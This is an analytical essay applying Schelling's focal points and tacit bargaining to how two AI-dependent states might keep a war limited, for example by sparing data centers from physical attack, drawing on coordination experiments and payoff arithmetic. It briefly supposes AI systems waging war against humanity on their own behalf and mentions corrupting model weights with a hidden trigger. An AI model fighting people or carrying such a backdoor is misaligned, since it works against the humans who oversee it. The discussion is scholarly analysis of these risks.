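# Focal points and thresholds that could limit a war between AI powers

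## Limited war, tacit bargaining and focal points

In a limited war, each side chooses not to use some of the means it has, or not to attack some of the targets or places it could. In the late 1950s, the American economist Thomas Schelling tried to explain how enemies who cannot negotiate may still settle on the same limits. He was thinking of atomic weapons and the Soviet Union, but his account is also relevant to wars that states fight with advanced AI, and perhaps to wars that AI systems fight on their own behalf.

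Suppose that two states, A and B, have been at war for three weeks. On both sides, AI systems choose most of the targets, steer the drones and write the code used to break into enemy computers. A and B have made digital attacks (through computer networks or software) on each other's data centers, but neither has yet made a physical attack on one with missiles, drones or explosives, though both could. The data centers hold the compute (the chips and buildings on which AI systems run) that both war efforts need, and each government fears that a physical attack on one would lead to attacks on power stations and cities. Both would rather keep data centers off limits to physical attack, but A cannot simply propose this, because each side has language models (AI systems trained mainly on human text) that can write a convincing order or peace offer in any official's name. Neither side therefore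 believes messages from the other, and even a genuine offer would look like a trick to gain time.

A and B are AI powers because their war efforts depend on advanced AI. The term also covers an AI system, or a group of them, that itself decides how to fight. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, describes several forms such a belligerent could take: a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a union, company or government of different AIs. Schelling wrote about governments run by people, and his reasoning applies to A and B with little change. It is much less clear whether it applies to AI systems that decide for themselves.

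In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) called bargaining tacit when communication is incomplete or impossible. A and B bargain tacitly because they cannot trust what they hear. Other enemies could talk but choose not to, since a government may worry that offering to negotiate will make it look eager, or may want the other side to keep fearing a war without limits.

When adversaries make no explicit offers, each side has to convey its proposals through the pattern of its actions. Schelling made this point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. If A breaks into B's data centers every night for a month but never fires at the buildings, B can read that pattern as a proposal and answer it by doing the same.

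If B does, the two have a limit, which is a rule of restraint that both sides follow in a war, whether or not they ever agreed to it. The threshold is the recognisable step that shows a side has abandoned the limit, in this case the first missile strike on a data center. A threshold need not be visible to everyone. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of escalation by the American research institute RAND, describes thresholds as existing in the minds of the participants. In its example from NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, alliance planners chose cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defense target because they suited the job, not knowing that Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders would see the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

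### How expectations meet

Schelling began with people who want the same thing. In his example, a husband and wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed on where to meet. Each wants to go where the other will go, so he has to work out where she would expect him to expect her to go, and this reasoning can continue indefinitely. Couples nonetheless often find each other, because both go to a place that seems obvious to them and that each is fairly sure seems obvious to the other.

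Such a place is a focal point, an option that each side expects the other to choose because it stands out to both. An option is salient to an observer when it stands out to them from the alternatives.

Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he called an unscientific sample. When asked to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner's answer, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked to meet a stranger in New York without an agreed place or time, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He noted that his sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the choice of station. This weakens the test, but it also illustrates his point that salience depends on the people involved. He wrote that people lost on a round plain may all walk to its center, but only mathematicians would expect to meet at the center of gravity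 of an irregular one.

Unlike the couple, enemies disagree about which meeting place is best. In Schelling's simplest test with a conflict of interest, two people divide $100 by each writing down a claim without communicating. If the claims add up to $100 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

It is worth seeing why calculation alone cannot settle this. If you are sure that your partner will claim $70, your best claim is $30. If you are sure of $20, it is $80. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is therefore what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. Counting in whole cents there are 10,001 such pairs, and nothing in the payoffs tells the players which one to expect. Yet 36 of 40 people claimed $50. (Two of the other four claimed $49 and $49.99.)

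The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that when a game has several equilibria, anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws attention to one of them can lead everyone to expect it. It is then rational for everyone to act on that expectation, so a focal point needs no enforcer. But a focal point can help A and B limit a war only if holding back is each side's best choice so long as it expects the other to hold back.

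### When the obvious choice is unfair

An equal split of $100 is both obvious and fair, so that test cannot show which quality led people to choose it. Schelling also ran tests that could separate the two. In one, two players again chose heads or tails. Matching on heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, matching on tails paid the reverse, and a mismatch paid nothing. Most players chose heads, both among those who would earn more from heads (16 of 22) and among those who would earn more from tails (15 of 22). Schelling thought the second group accepted the smaller prize because they expected the others to count on heads and had no way to suggest tails.

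Schelling also changed which facts stood out without changing the underlying problem. In one version, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax without communicating. Most respondents chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, the incomes no longer stood out, and most respondents chose an even split.

Schelling concluded that people who badly need to agree will accept an arbitrary or lopsided result if it is the only one both can find. Suppose that A keeps its compute in four huge data centers and B has spread its own over two hundred small ones. A rule against physical attacks on data centers would then protect A far more than B. Schelling's reasoning suggests that B may accept the rule anyway, because there is no other rule that A would recognise.

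Later experiments give reason to doubt that focal points work well when the players' interests conflict. Even in Schelling's own heads-or-tails groups, a favoured and an unfavoured player drawn at random would have matched only about 58 percent of the time, against 50 percent for two people tossing coins. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich ran a more careful version in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), and a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020), gives the results. When matching on either option paid each player $5, 76 percent chose the option labelled X over the one labelled Y, which implies a matching rate of 64 percent. When matching on X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and matching on Y did the reverse, only 52 percent chose X and the matching rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent from tossing coins.

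The players in that experiment risked $5 for the sake of ten cents, which suggests that a small unfairness could still cause a quarrel with a war at stake. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested the effect of the stakes, with payoffs ranging from a tenth of the original amounts to three times as much. Higher stakes led more people to choose the salient option when both players earned the same from it, but made no difference when their earnings differed.

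Some evidence does support Schelling. Isoni and colleagues also describe games in which two players claim discs of money on a board and earn nothing if both claim the same one. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three quarters of the players claimed the disc nearer to their own side, including those whose nearer disc was worth less. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, nearness no longer significantly improved coordination. People therefore seem to follow a salient cue when doing so loses them only a little money.

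These are single choices by strangers who mostly could not see what the other was choosing. A and B can watch each other for weeks and adjust, which should make a common rule easier to find but also gives the disadvantaged side time to push for a better one. In a version of the disc game in which players could see and revise each other's claims for 90 seconds, they first made sure that no money went to waste, then tried to keep the shares equal, and used nearness mainly to decide who got the larger share. Someone judging a proposed limit should probably count a large imbalance against it more heavily than Schelling did.

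### A difference in kind

Schelling concluded that the parties to a war must be ready to accept a limit that favours their enemy or is a needless nuisance to both sides. He also concluded that a tacit limit must differ from its alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

The reason is what each side infers from a concession. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent and retreats to 50 can hold there, because 50 is a recognisable place to stop. If he retreats to 49, the other side will assume that he is still retreating. (In a test with two armies on a map, most of Schelling's subjects stopped at the river for much the same reason.) The same holds for a side that is escalating a war. If A destroys one of B's data centers and means to stop at ten, B can't infer that limit from the first strike, or even the fifth.

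Schelling's first example was poison gas. In the Second World War, Japan used it against Chinese troops, but Germany and the Western Allies did not use it against each other, and Schelling regarded the understanding behind this restraint as largely tacit. All the European participants had signed a treaty on gas, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but in the excerpts that Isegoria reprints, Schelling argues that the treaty does not by itself explain the restraint. It gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, backed by the prospect that the victim of a breach would reply in kind.

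He then asked what other rule the two sides could have found. They might have allowed gas against soldiers only, or only for defending forces, or only after a warning. Some of these rules would have made military sense, and some might have affected the two sides more evenly. But unlike "no gas", each leaves open how much gas could be used, where and in what circumstances, and two enemies guessing separately would have been unlikely to guess the same answers. If their first guesses had not matched, they might have had no second chance to settle on any limit.

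The other example is the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. Within its limits the fighting was savage, with a density of fire and manpower comparable to the campaigns of the world wars, but the United States used no atomic weapons. By the time Schelling's book appeared, some atomic weapons were small enough for ground troops to use locally, and some strategists argued that these were simply another form of artillery. Schelling accepted much of the physics behind this argument but rejected its conclusion. He argued that because atomic weapons came in every size, no particular size stood out as the place to stop. A government that used a small one could not show its enemy why the next would not be somewhat bigger. Both sides could recognise zero as a limit, but he doubted that they could recognise any other number.

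Schelling proposed testing this by asking several people to write down, separately and in as much detail as they like, a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They would win a prize only if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that anyone who chose something other than a simple, all-or-nothing rule would match few of the others or none, but he reported no results. Anyone can run the same exercise on a proposed limit for AI powers. More people would presumably choose "no physical attacks on data centers" than "no physical attacks on data centers above 50 megawatts".

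Schelling thought the line between atomic and other weapons rested on a tradition of treating atomic weapons as different, not on physics. Each war fought without them strengthened the tradition, and a first use might end it for good.

Schelling wrote that his analysis gave "no new strong sense of probability". He thought there was better evidence on whether a war could stay limited in the fact that Korea had, and that Germany and the Western Allies had not used gas on each other. His analysis offered a better idea of where to look for the terms of an agreement. He saw no assurance that the next war would produce one in time, so he went on to ask what governments could prepare beforehand.

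## How to test whether a proposed limit could hold

Schelling never drew up a checklist, but his argument and the game theory that followed it suggest five tests for a proposed limit:

1. The limit differs in kind from its alternatives, and not only in degree.
2. No rival limit is equally obvious.
3. Each side could see a breach, and tell who committed it, in time to respond.
4. Both sides could commit the same breach, so the victim could reply in kind.
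5. A side that crosses first gains less than the limit is worth to it.

Two enemies can more easily find the same limit if it marks a difference in kind and no other limit competes with it. The other tests concern whether they would keep to it.

### Finding the same limit

A limit has to rest on a difference in kind because each side must infer it from what the other does. When the United States supported French forces in Indochina in the early 1950s, it sent material but no people, and Schelling thought this a persuasive limit. He thought that air support could also have been recognisable as limited to the air. Ground troops would be harder to limit in this way, because a government that has sent some has no obvious way to show that it will not send more.

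A bare number can still work if both sides have heard the same person name it. In one of Schelling's puzzles, the owner of $16 and the person who found it could not agree on a reward, and a respected mediator told each of them separately that $5 would be reasonable. The two then had to write down their claims without talking. All 15 people who tried the puzzle, eight as owner and seven as finder, settled on $5.

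An obvious limit is of little use if another is just as obvious, since each side may settle on a different one. On Schelling's map of two armies, a road would have been as plausible a stopping line as the river, but there were several roads and only one river. The 15 people who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. Another of his maps showed one house and many crossroads. The 11 people who went to the house all met, while the 4 who went to crossroads each chose a different one. When he drew many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. These trials were small and informal, but they suggest that whether a feature is the only one of its type can matter more than how striking it is.

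In a more formal experiment that Mehta, Starmer and Sugden published in 1992, a rival focal point drew many players away from an equal split. According to a review by Isoni and colleagues, two players had to divide £10 by each naming a claim, and got nothing if the claims came to more than £10. The experimenters had dealt four aces, together worth the £10, between the two at random. When each player held two aces, 95 percent asked for £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, a three-to-one split became a rival to the equal split, and only about half of the players in either position asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50. Among those with three aces, 12 percent asked for £7.50 and 24 percent asked for £6, perhaps as a compromise, though a claim of £6 against a claim of £5 leaves both players with nothing.

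Even "equal" can have two meanings. The same review describes bargaining experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which two players divided 100 chances in a lottery that offered each of them a different prize. Players who knew only their own prize usually split the chances evenly. Players who knew both prizes often gave more chances to the one with the smaller prize, so that both could expect to win the same amount. Suppose again that A has four huge data centers and B has two hundred small ones. A might think an equal rule lets each side destroy the same number of buildings, while B might think it lets each side destroy the same share of the other's compute.

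A government that dislikes a limit can also propose rival versions of it. Schelling suggested that a negotiator who cannot bring the obvious outcome close to what he wants should confuse the issue by finding several definitions for every term. Someone judging a proposed limit should therefore ask how many other versions a government that opposes it could plausibly put forward.

### Seeing a breach and answering it

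A limit restrains a side only if that side expects the other to notice a breach. If B could burn down one of A's data centers and pass the damage off as an electrical fire, B could break the limit without consequences. A must also be able to tell who carried out an attack, because a third state, C, might gain from a wider war between A and B and could attack A in a way that made B look responsible.

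How quickly A needs to know depends on how quickly it has to respond. Goldstein warns that AI systems may make decisions very quickly and force people to decide just as fast, which makes errors more likely. Investigators who can trace an attack within a week are of little help if A's AI systems choose a reply within a minute. A slower reply would give the investigators time, but A could safely wait only if it would still be able to respond afterwards.

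Once the victim knows who broke the limit, it needs a suitable reply. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* that Goldstein quotes, Schelling asked whether the other side has an equivalent step, or whether the step is unavailable to it or meaningless for it. This matters partly because a reply in kind is easy to interpret. If B fires a missile at a data center and A does the same, B can see what A is answering. If A instead sinks one of B's ships, B has to guess whether A is punishing the breach or starting a new campaign. Schelling similarly argued that an attack in one area at least suggests where the fighting might stay, while a reply somewhere else may suggest that the war no longer has boundaries.

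The other reason is that a side that could suffer the same breach has something to lose by committing it. In 1962 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States should target an enemy's military forces, not its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible incentive to spare American cities. His argument works only if both sides have cities. Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs at war would have many such things in common.

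This test is probably less strict than the others. To deter a breach, the victim must be able to hurt the attacker in return, but not necessarily in the same way. If A has no satellites, B might still spare A's undersea cables for fear of losing its own satellites. But the two sides would then need to share a second expectation, that cables and satellites are equivalent.

### The gain from crossing first

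Goldstein's payoff table can be used to calculate how much the two sides must trust each other for a limit to hold. Each side chooses between limited and total war, and the table lists each side's payoff for every combination of choices.

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a limited war | A 0.4, B 0.4 | A 0, B 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | A 0.3, B 0 | A 0.1, B 0.1 |

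The numbers are illustrative and can be read as shares of whatever the two sides are fighting over. In Goldstein's account of bargaining, a side with an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the prize can expect 0.4 of it. On the same reading, a total war by both sides destroys four fifths of the prize. The table can also be applied to a single limit, with "limited" meaning that a side keeps the limit and "total" meaning that it crosses it.

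Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Each side does best by doing what the other does, whether that is holding back or fighting a total war. So A's choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to B holding back. A can expect 0.4*q* if it holds back and 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) if it fights a total war. The two are equal when *q* is 0.5, so A does better by holding back only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

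Now suppose surprise becomes more valuable, and a side that fights a total war against a restrained enemy gets 0.38 instead of 0.3. Mutual restraint still gives both sides their best result, but A now has to be 83 percent confident that B will hold back. With the other payoffs unchanged, the required confidence is 0.1 divided by (0.5 − *T*), where *T* is what a side gets by crossing first. It is 33 percent when *T* is 0.2, 67 percent when *T* is 0.35, and 100 percent when *T* is 0.4.

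Because the required confidence rises so steeply near 0.4, a small change in weapons can undo a limit that looked safe. This is a particular worry with AI powers, since Goldstein expects some AI capabilities to improve in sudden jumps. The limit also depends on whichever side is more tempted to cross it. If A would get 0.38 by crossing first and B would get 0.3, A needs 83 percent confidence in B, while B needs only 50 percent confidence in A. But B may know how much confidence A needs and doubt that A has it.

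A and B can make restraint easier by making surprise attacks less damaging. Suppose each side keeps enough spare compute to get 0.05 instead of 0 when the other crosses first. Even if the attacker still gets 0.3, the required confidence falls from 50 to 33 percent, because misplaced trust now does less damage. If the spare compute also reduces what the attacker gains, the required confidence falls further.

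Promises do much less to make a limit hold. A side planning a total war gets 0.3 if its enemy holds back and 0.1 if the enemy does not, so it wants the enemy to expect restraint. A sincere side wants the same. Both would therefore promise restraint, so the promise alone gives the other side no reason to believe it.

If crossing first is worth more than 0.4, A does better by crossing, whatever B does. Crossing gets A more than 0.4 if B holds back, and 0.1 instead of 0 if B crosses. The same is true for B. The stag hunt has become a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both held back. If each side decided only once whether to cross, both could see the limit clearly, know that the other saw it too, and still have good reason to cross it.

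### When the same choice comes round again

Most wars involve many such decisions, and the prospect of later ones can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoners' dilemma. In a simple example from Myerson, two players first play a prisoners' dilemma in which each earns 3 if both are friendly, but a player who attacks a friendly opponent earns 5. They then play a stag hunt in which each earns 5 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive. If both follow the rule "be friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on", an attacker would gain 2 in the first game but lose 3 in the second, so neither attacks.

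The same reasoning applies if A and B face the choice in Goldstein's table every month and neither knows when the war will end. Suppose crossing first is worth 0.6, well above the 0.4 at which a limit fails in a single decision. If a breach ends restraint for good, the side that crosses gains 0.2 in the first month (0.6 instead of 0.4) and loses 0.3 in every later month (0.1 instead of 0.4). If each side gives next month a weight of *w* relative to this one, the later losses add up to 0.3 × *w*/(1 − *w*). These losses are at least as large as the 0.2 gain when *w* is 0.4 or more, so A and B can then keep the limit.

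That weight depends on how likely the war is to continue, as well as on patience. A government may care about next month as much as this one, but if it sees only a 30 percent chance that the war will last that long, its weight is 0.3 and it does better by crossing the limit now. Limits should therefore be weakest when one side thinks the end is near, perhaps because it expects to win with one more blow or to lose everything anyway.

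The weight also has to be higher if a breach takes longer to discover. If B could cross the line for three months before A noticed, B would collect the extra 0.2 three times and would need a weight of 0.74 to be better off holding back.

Punishment does not have to be permanent to deter a breach. If each breach led to one month of total war and then a return to the limit, the required weight would be 0.67. With two months of total war, it would be 0.46, close to the 0.4 needed when a breach ends restraint for good. In this example, the first two months provide most of the deterrent effect of permanent punishment.

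Even so, A and B might not hold back. Myerson points out that repeated games between patient players generally have a wide range of equilibria. Total war every month is one of them here, since neither side gains by holding back alone. A and B still need an obvious limit so that both know which acts to treat as breaches and what to expect if neither commits one.

### False alarms

Suppose that A and B permit digital attacks on data centers but not physical ones, and that neither side has so far mistaken a permitted attack for a breach. If a permitted attack causes something that looks like bomb damage in 5 percent of months, and each month is independent of the others, the chance of a year without a false alarm is 54 percent (0.95^12). The chance of two such years in a row is 29 percent. If the monthly rate were 1 percent, the chance for one year would be 89 percent.

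If every alarm ended restraint for good, the limit would have little better than an even chance of lasting a year, even if nobody broke it. The incentive to keep the limit would barely change. In the example where crossing first yields 0.6, the required weight rises only from 0.40 to 0.42. But A and B would eventually go to total war by mistake, with no way back. That is the main harm, and it is a strong reason to prefer a short punishment.

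How A should react to an alarm depends on how common real breaches are. Suppose B breaks the limit in 1 percent of months and A always notices. In a thousand months, A would see 10 real breaches and about 50 false alarms, so 83 percent of alarms would be false. In Goldstein's original table, where A needs only 50 percent confidence in B, a single alarm should not end A's restraint. If the payoff from surprise is 0.38, A needs 83 percent confidence, and one alarm leaves it with no margin.

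Automation could produce many more false alarms, because a system that judges every incident has many chances to be wrong. If A's AI systems assessed 100 incidents a day and wrongly reported a breach once in every 10,000 assessments, the chance of a year without a false alarm would be about 3 percent. These rates are invented, and a real test would need realistic ones. But an error rate that sounds very low for a single judgment may be far too high over the course of a war.

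### Experiments with unequal payoffs

The arithmetic applies only if both sides have identified the same limit. Experiments can test whether people do this, and how much harder it is when an option favors one player.

People coordinate well when their interests do not conflict. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) studied games in which the players wanted only to match. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes what appears to be this experiment. When the researchers asked people for the first year or English city that came to mind, many gave their year of birth or their home town. When people could earn money by matching an anonymous partner, most chose 1990, then the current year, and London. They looked for an answer that would stand out to both partners instead of the one that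 stood out to them personally.

Unequal payoffs disrupt this, as an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich showed. The *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points Is Limited"* contains their instructions. Each student circled X or Y, playing once against a random, anonymous classmate, and would collect any winnings a week later. In another version, students imagined choosing between the Sears Tower in Chicago and the less famous AT&T Building across the street. If their choices matched, they would get $100 each, or $100 for one and $110 for the other in the unequal game.

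Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated the X and Y games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg, using the same payoffs but in units worth €0.40. For both experiments, the matching rate is an estimate of how often two players would match, calculated by pairing everyone in one role with everyone in the other. In the German experiment, 71 of the 76 players in one role and all 66 in the other chose X when the payoffs were equal, which gives a matching rate of 93 percent. When the payoffs differed by 0.1 units, or four cents, only 34 of the 76 and 37 of the 66 chose X, and the rate fell to 49 percent.

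| Payoffs to the two players when they match | Matching rate, Crawford and colleagues | Matching rate, van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.10 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 47% | 50% |

The matching rate fell sharply at the smallest difference, and larger differences did not lower it further. But in the original experiment, the reasons pairs failed to match changed with the size of the difference. When it was ten cents, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than the players who stood to lose from it, so many pairs failed to match out of a kind of politeness. When it was $1 or $5, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

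Van Elten and Penczynski also studied the players' reasoning. Each student had a teammate, and the computer picked one of their two final decisions at random as the team's choice. Before the final decisions, a student could persuade the teammate only by sending a suggested choice and a message explaining it. Research assistants then classified the messages. In the equal game, 56 messages contained some reasoning about what other players would do, and 48 of these started from the idea that X stood out. In the game with the four-cent difference, there were 92 such messages. Only 9 started from the labels, while 70 started from the idea that players would want the higher payoff for themselves. The same students played both games, and X was equally visible in both, so neither the players nor the labels explain the difference.

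One student in the four-cent game, whose team would earn more from X, thought four cents was little enough to give up. But the student expected the other team to think the same and choose X, and so recommended X. A student who stopped one step earlier would have recommended Y. Being generous was no safer than being greedy, because players still couldn't tell how many steps ahead the other team was thinking.

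A cue seems to work better when it links each player to particular items. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) used the game in which players claim discs of money on a board, and compared boards where each disc lay nearer to one player with boards where position favoured neither. When the discs had the same value, nearness raised players' expected earnings from 47 to 84 percent of the available money. With discs worth 6 and 5, it raised them from 49 to 65 percent. With 8 and 3, they rose only from 46 to 51 percent, and with 10 and 1 there was no significant improvement. The rule "each of us takes what is nearest" may therefore still work under a mild conflict of interest that makes an arbitrary label like X fail.

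The disadvantaged player could object to such a rule because it gives them less than the other player or because another rule would give them more. In 2020, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated these two reasons with the pizza night game, in which a husband and wife need to choose the same one of two pizza restaurants, and she will enjoy the meal more than he will at either. Players in this game chose the same option less often than when payoffs were equal, but more often than when each player preferred a different option, even if one earned 17 and the other 4. So a lopsided limit may be acceptable if every available alternative is lopsided in the same direction. It is more likely to fail if a rival limit would suit the disadvantaged side better, which is another reason to look for rival limits first.

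Not knowing what the other side stands to gain does not seem to help. In another experiment described in Isoni and colleagues' review, players knew what the discs were worth to themselves but not to their partners, so they could not tell whether their interests conflicted. They claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew that their interests conflicted. This is discouraging because A and B will rarely know how much a limit is worth to each other.

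The same review reports some conditions that helped. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, two players could coordinate in either of two ways, each of which gave one player 600 points and the other 200. In 19 percent of cases, they reached the outcome that one particular player preferred. When that player could send a single non-binding message, the figure rose to 96 percent. But in that game a player who misled the other earned nothing, whereas in Goldstein's table a side that promises restraint and then attacks gets 0.3. In a study by Sitzia and Zheng, pairs of people chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed only slightly. This is mildly encouraging, since governments usually make decisions about war in groups.

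An obvious division has some influence in open bargaining, but players also have time for brinkmanship. In the 90-second version of the disc game, both players in many pairs claimed the most valuable disc until one gave way just before the end, according to the American Economic Association. On one board whose layout favoured the left-hand player, that player earned an average of 10 percent more over 72 matches, although the layout did not affect the rules.

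### From small sums to war

These experiments are most useful for judging whether two sides would find the same limit. They isolate that question by having people play for real money without conferring, and the results are a strong reason for caution. Higher stakes may not solve the problem by making people concentrate harder. Parravano and Poulsen found that tripling the payoffs did not help players coordinate when the payoffs were unequal, although nobody has shown that the same would hold for stakes millions of times larger, such as the fate of cities.

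The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether the sides would keep a limit. In the matching games, two players who choose differently both get nothing, so neither has any reason to cross a line that the other respects. In Goldstein's table, a side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy still gets 0.3. Two governments could pass every Crawford-type experiment and then break the limit in its first week because the advantage of surprise was too great. Estimates of the military gain from crossing first therefore matter more to this question than evidence about coordination.

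The players were also usually students at the same university, whereas two governments at war may read the same cue differently. In a 2014 study included in the review, Jackson and Xing had people in the United States and India choose between three coloured options. Two options paid one player more than the other, and the third paid both players the same amount, in between the unequal payments. Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt that drew attention to an unequal option, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt for the equal one. A test of a proposed limit should therefore use people from both states, preferably people who have advised on military decisions.

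Real confrontations have the right stakes, but nobody controls the conditions. Sugden suggested to the American Economic Association that the United States may have stayed out of Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union may have backed down over Cuba in 1962, because each tacitly conceded the other's sphere of influence. That fits Schelling's account. But each government also had strong military reasons to avoid a fight so close to its rival's territory, so we cannot tell from these two cases alone how much of the restraint came from an obvious line.

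## Digital attacks allowed, physical attacks forbidden

Under this limit, each side may attack anything it can reach through computer networks or software, but neither may use missiles, drones, explosives or any other physical force. The threshold is the first physical attack, however little damage it does. Two AI powers that have not yet attacked each other physically could follow the rule throughout their conflict. A and B already fight each other with drones, so they could follow it only in part of the war, such as everywhere behind the front.

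The rule classifies attacks by their means, so it permits a digital attack that opens a dam and floods a town but forbids a drone strike on an empty shed. A rule based on effects would forbid certain kinds of harm, such as death or physical destruction, however the attacker caused them. If A follows one rule and B the other, each may keep the limit as it understands it and still believe that the other has broken it.

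### Why the line stands out

Digital and physical attacks need different tools, and different people usually carry them out. The United States, for example, has a separate Cyber Command. *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) says that a physical operation has immediate effects that the victim can attribute to an enemy, while the effects of a digital one may cascade, stay hidden for some time and leave no sign of who was responsible. Most digital attacks cause no explosion and kill no one. In Schelling's exercise, where people try to write down the same limit, many should choose "no physical attacks" because it needs no number.

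*The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine* (Farrell and Glaser, 2017) argues that if states see digital and physical attacks as different in kind, answering one with the other may look like escalation even when the damage is the same. In its example, a digital attack stops trading on the New York Stock Exchange for weeks, and the United States responds by destroying property of equal value in the business district of the enemy's capital, without hurting anyone. Farrell and Glaser expect that other states would see this as a substantial escalation.

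Their intuition changes when the target is military. They doubt that a physical strike on an important military system would look like escalation if the enemy had already disabled a similar system by digital means. They treat digital attacks on armed forces as part of conventional warfare, as electronic warfare already is. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, likewise describes operations that cross between physical and digital domains in the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and Israel's operations in Iran that June. So the line is probably clearest for civilian targets, or before any physical fighting has begun. By the third week of their war, A and B would have to separate digital attacks from physical ones after their forces had been using them together.

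### Where the line blurs

Malware can wreck machinery. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. A rule that separates digital from physical attacks by the means used permits such an attack, although engineers inspecting the damage may at first be unable to tell whether software or a saboteur caused it.

A digital attack can also kill without breaking anything. Suppose B switches off a regional power grid in A, and three days later a hospital's generators run out of fuel and patients on ventilators die. B used no physical force and may not have intended any deaths, but A still has to account for them.

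Cutting an undersea cable presents the reverse problem. If a ship's crew drags an anchor across the cable, the only result may be lost network traffic, which a digital attack could also have caused, but the limit forbids it because the means is physical. A hijacked drone is even harder to classify. If B's hackers fly one of A's armed drones into A's fuel depot, B has used only software to cause an explosion.

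For AI powers, the most important case is an attack on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. An attacker who copies the weights can run the AI on their own compute, and one who alters them might make the AI misjudge targets, or behave normally until it meets a hidden trigger. Both can be done without breaking a machine or hurting anyone at the time.

The table compares three rules that A and B might each see as the obvious one. Nobody dies in these cases unless the row mentions deaths.

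| Attack | "No physical means" | "No physical damage" | "No deaths" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware wrecks machinery | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Digital attack cuts power and patients die | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ship cuts an undersea cable | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Hackers crash the enemy's drone into a depot | Unclear | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Hackers steal or corrupt model weights | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

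Farrell and Glaser note that states might also draw the line between damage that is easy to observe and damage that is not, between military and civilian targets, or between temporarily disabling systems and permanently destroying them. The limit therefore does poorly on the test of having no equally obvious rival. The extremes are still clear, since all three rules in the table forbid a missile that kills people and permit an attack that takes down a website. A and B could avoid most misunderstandings by staying away from the cases in between, if both were willing to give up some of their most useful digital attacks.

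### Means or effects

*You can't cyber in here, this is the War Room!* (Kliem, 2017) describes a growing consensus among lawyers that the effects of a digital attack should decide whether it counts as a use of force under the United Nations Charter, or as an armed attack that gives the victim a right of self-defense. American doctrine has leaned the same way. In its 2015 strategy, which Farrell and Glaser quote, the Defense Department promised to answer digital attacks with whatever instruments of power seemed appropriate.

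Kliem rejects the consensus, partly because it is hard to establish who carried out a digital attack and partly because governments could abuse the rule. A state that wanted a war could claim that a digital attack had done enough harm to justify one. This favours drawing the line by the means of attack, since a missile strike would be harder to invent. But these legal rules concern when a state may resort to force. A and B are already at war, so the rules matter to them mainly as a clue to what the other side expects.

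A government can also keep a promise about means more reliably than a promise about effects, because it controls its means much better. It can order its forces to fire nothing, but it cannot be sure that a digital attack will kill nobody. Stuxnet infected many computers that its makers had no reason to attack, though it did no physical damage outside Iran's nuclear complex. Farrell and Glaser point out that an attack on one part of a power grid can set off failures across the rest, and that the damage from a digital attack generally strays further from what the attacker planned than the damage from a physical one.

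The victim sees the dark city and the deaths at once, but may need days to find out whether a digital or physical attack caused them. A state might even exploit this by launching a digital attack precisely because it could get out of hand, to show how much risk it will accept. Schelling wrote about threats that leave something to chance, and Farrell and Glaser extend the idea to attacks. The state would obey the rule against physical attacks while making a wider war more likely.

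### How people respond to the same harm

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans care about the means of an attack when the effects are the same. They published the research in 2019, after giving early figures in an article for Good Authority. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and had each read about one attack on American infrastructure. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, lists nine versions of an attack on a power plant, which combine three means (digital, conventional or nuclear) with three results (economic loss, loss of life or nuclear fallout).

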